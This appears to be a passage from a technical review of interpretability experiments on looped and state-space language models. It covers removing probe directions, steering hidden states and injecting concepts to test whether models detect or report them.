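On two state-tracking tasks, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing all the collected directions caused a relative loss of 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. Removing one direction had suggested that the models did not need the information, but removing more of it suggested that they did.

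These states have only 128 dimensions, so the effect of removing many of the probe's directions must be compared carefully with that of removing random ones. On a bracket-counting task, removing 100 random directions caused relative losses of 31% to 64%. The difference was clearer with 32 directions in a transformer and two models of another type, Mamba and Mamba-2. Removing the probe's directions caused relative losses of 56% to 83%, while removing random ones caused losses of less than 4%.

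One small Mamba model was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate on a task where chance was 50%, but the model solved the task as well as before. The model evidently did not need a linearly readable form of the label at that layer. It may have used a nonlinear form, which this method does not reliably remove.

A large effect from removing a single direction is also ambiguous. In the bracket-counting transformer, removing one direction lowered task accuracy by nearly a third even though the label remained readable, so the model was sensitive to losing one form of the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that a probe's direction can also mix features the model uses with features it does not. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number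 of features that mattered only to the probe.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where an intervention has the most effect. On the bracket task, probes on a fine-tuned Pythia-160M were most accurate at layer 11, the last in the model, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. Jiang also found that the layer where removal did the most damage came before the layer where probes were most accurate in the other two pretrained models. These tests removed only one direction, so they measure how sensitive the model is to losing that direction, not where it most needs the information.

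Looped models add another difficulty because later loops can repair a change made in an earlier one. Ouro's later loops did this when Wang and Reid removed a single concept direction from its second loop. Removing ten did far more damage, and not only because of the number removed, since removing ten random concept directions left 87% to 97% of answers correct across the models they tested. A test on a single loop can therefore miss a dependence that appears when more directions are removed or when the removal continues through later loops.

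### Adding a direction

If a probe predicts success, adding its direction to the hidden state might make success more likely. Kirin tested this on a version of Ouro-2.6B, first checking that the intervention worked mechanically. Adding a vector of zero strength left the output unchanged, stronger vectors had larger effects, and the effects lasted about 32 tokens.

Kirin then chose directions in seven ways, including the probe's weights, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, and small networks trained to choose a direction. These directions changed the outputs, but none of the methods consistently improved success on new questions. One of the small networks increased its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size.

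A small amount of additional training did not clearly help either. Kirin trained extra weights to associate adding a fixed direction with correct answers and subtracting it with incorrect ones. On 90 new questions, adding the direction raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval from −3.6 to 5.0, so a useful improvement is still possible.

A direction can predict success without causing it. For example, if a probe detects that a puzzle is easy, adding its direction will not make a hard puzzle easier. Kirin suggests other possible reasons for the failure. The effects may have changed unpredictably as they passed through the loops, the safe strengths may have been too small, or training may never have linked these directions to success. The directions also came from earlier probes, not from the one that predicted correctness from the first 48 tokens.

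Kirin cites a 2026 study by Sun and colleagues that improved performance on long problems by steering along the paths hidden states take during reasoning. Kirin's results therefore count against the particular directions and methods Kirin tested, but do not show that steering towards correct answers is impossible. Han and colleagues also attempted steering, but their setup failed its own check. They drew no causal conclusion, because an intervention that may not have worked cannot show whether the model uses the information.

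### Asking about an injected concept

Researchers can also add known information to a hidden state and ask the model about it. Chen and colleagues made vectors for 50 concepts in Ouro by subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts from each concept's state. They added a vector at one loop while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They tested models with one to eight loops, with 64 trials per concept, and used another language model to grade the replies.

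Detection, after subtracting false alarms, generally improved with more loops. But Ouro was more likely to detect a concept added near the last loop, and its ability to name the concept improved only when the concept was added in the last loop. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model does not monitor its hidden states continuously.

Later loops may instead have overwritten the earlier injections. Wang and Reid tested this on questions whose answers depend on an intermediate concept, which they replaced with another. Ouro's answer changed to match the new concept in 38% of trials when they maintained the replacement through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when they made it at loop 2 alone. In the failures at loop 2, the new answer had a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens at the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, its median rank had fallen to 44 and the original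 answer ranked first again.

An injection in the last loop avoids this recovery, but it is so close to the output that it may directly raise the score of the word for the concept. The model could then name the concept without detecting the injection. Chen and colleagues' comparison cannot fully separate these explanations.

Wang and Reid found that replacing a concept a model was already using worked far better than adding a new one. When they replaced a concept that Huginn had computed and was about to name, the replacement appeared among the five most likely tokens in 124 of 126 cases. When they injected concepts that the model was not already computing, none of the 97 reached the top 100, although the strongest injections improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258.

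Ouro ranked a newly injected concept first in 31% of cases. Unlike Huginn, it was trained to make predictions after every loop, which could make new information easier to put into words. Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, also failed this test despite being much larger. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that training at every loop caused Ouro's success.

In a simpler task, Rubin and colleagues asked which of the nine sentences had been altered. They compared a linear probe's answer with the number the model gave the highest output score.

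| OLMo 3 32B | Layer where the vector was added | Probe accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe could easily read the location, but the model's answers were no better than chance. The model later learned to report the location well, although its success still depended strongly on where the researchers added the vector. The probe had 288 labelled examples for each fit and the model had none, so unequal training may explain part of the gap. Rubin and colleagues also note that their comparison does not show that the model's answers depend on the same features the probe reads.

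### Interpreting a failed test

A model may fail to report something because it cannot do the task. Wang and Reid gave Huginn a passage and asked it to name the author. The passage's language was easier to read from the model's internal representations when the language was relevant to the question, but the model named the correct author in none of eight cases. Changing how such a model represents language might not affect its accuracy, even if the model uses that representation.

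The decoding method can also limit how much information researchers find. Wang and Reid asked models to hold a list of words in mind and found that only 0.7 to 2.4 words were readable on average. Another way of decoding the same states roughly doubled these figures. Their main method also misses information that the model holds but is not currently using to choose the next token, so it cannot distinguish unused information from missing information.

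These experiments did not test whether Ouro's verdict on an answer depends on what a correctness probe reads. A direct test could take the hidden states for a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, swap only the parts that the probes use, and measure the change in the answer margin. Swaps between two correct solutions, and changes of the same size along random directions, would serve as controls. Researchers would need to repeat the swap on every remaining loop, since Ouro might otherwise restore the original verdict.
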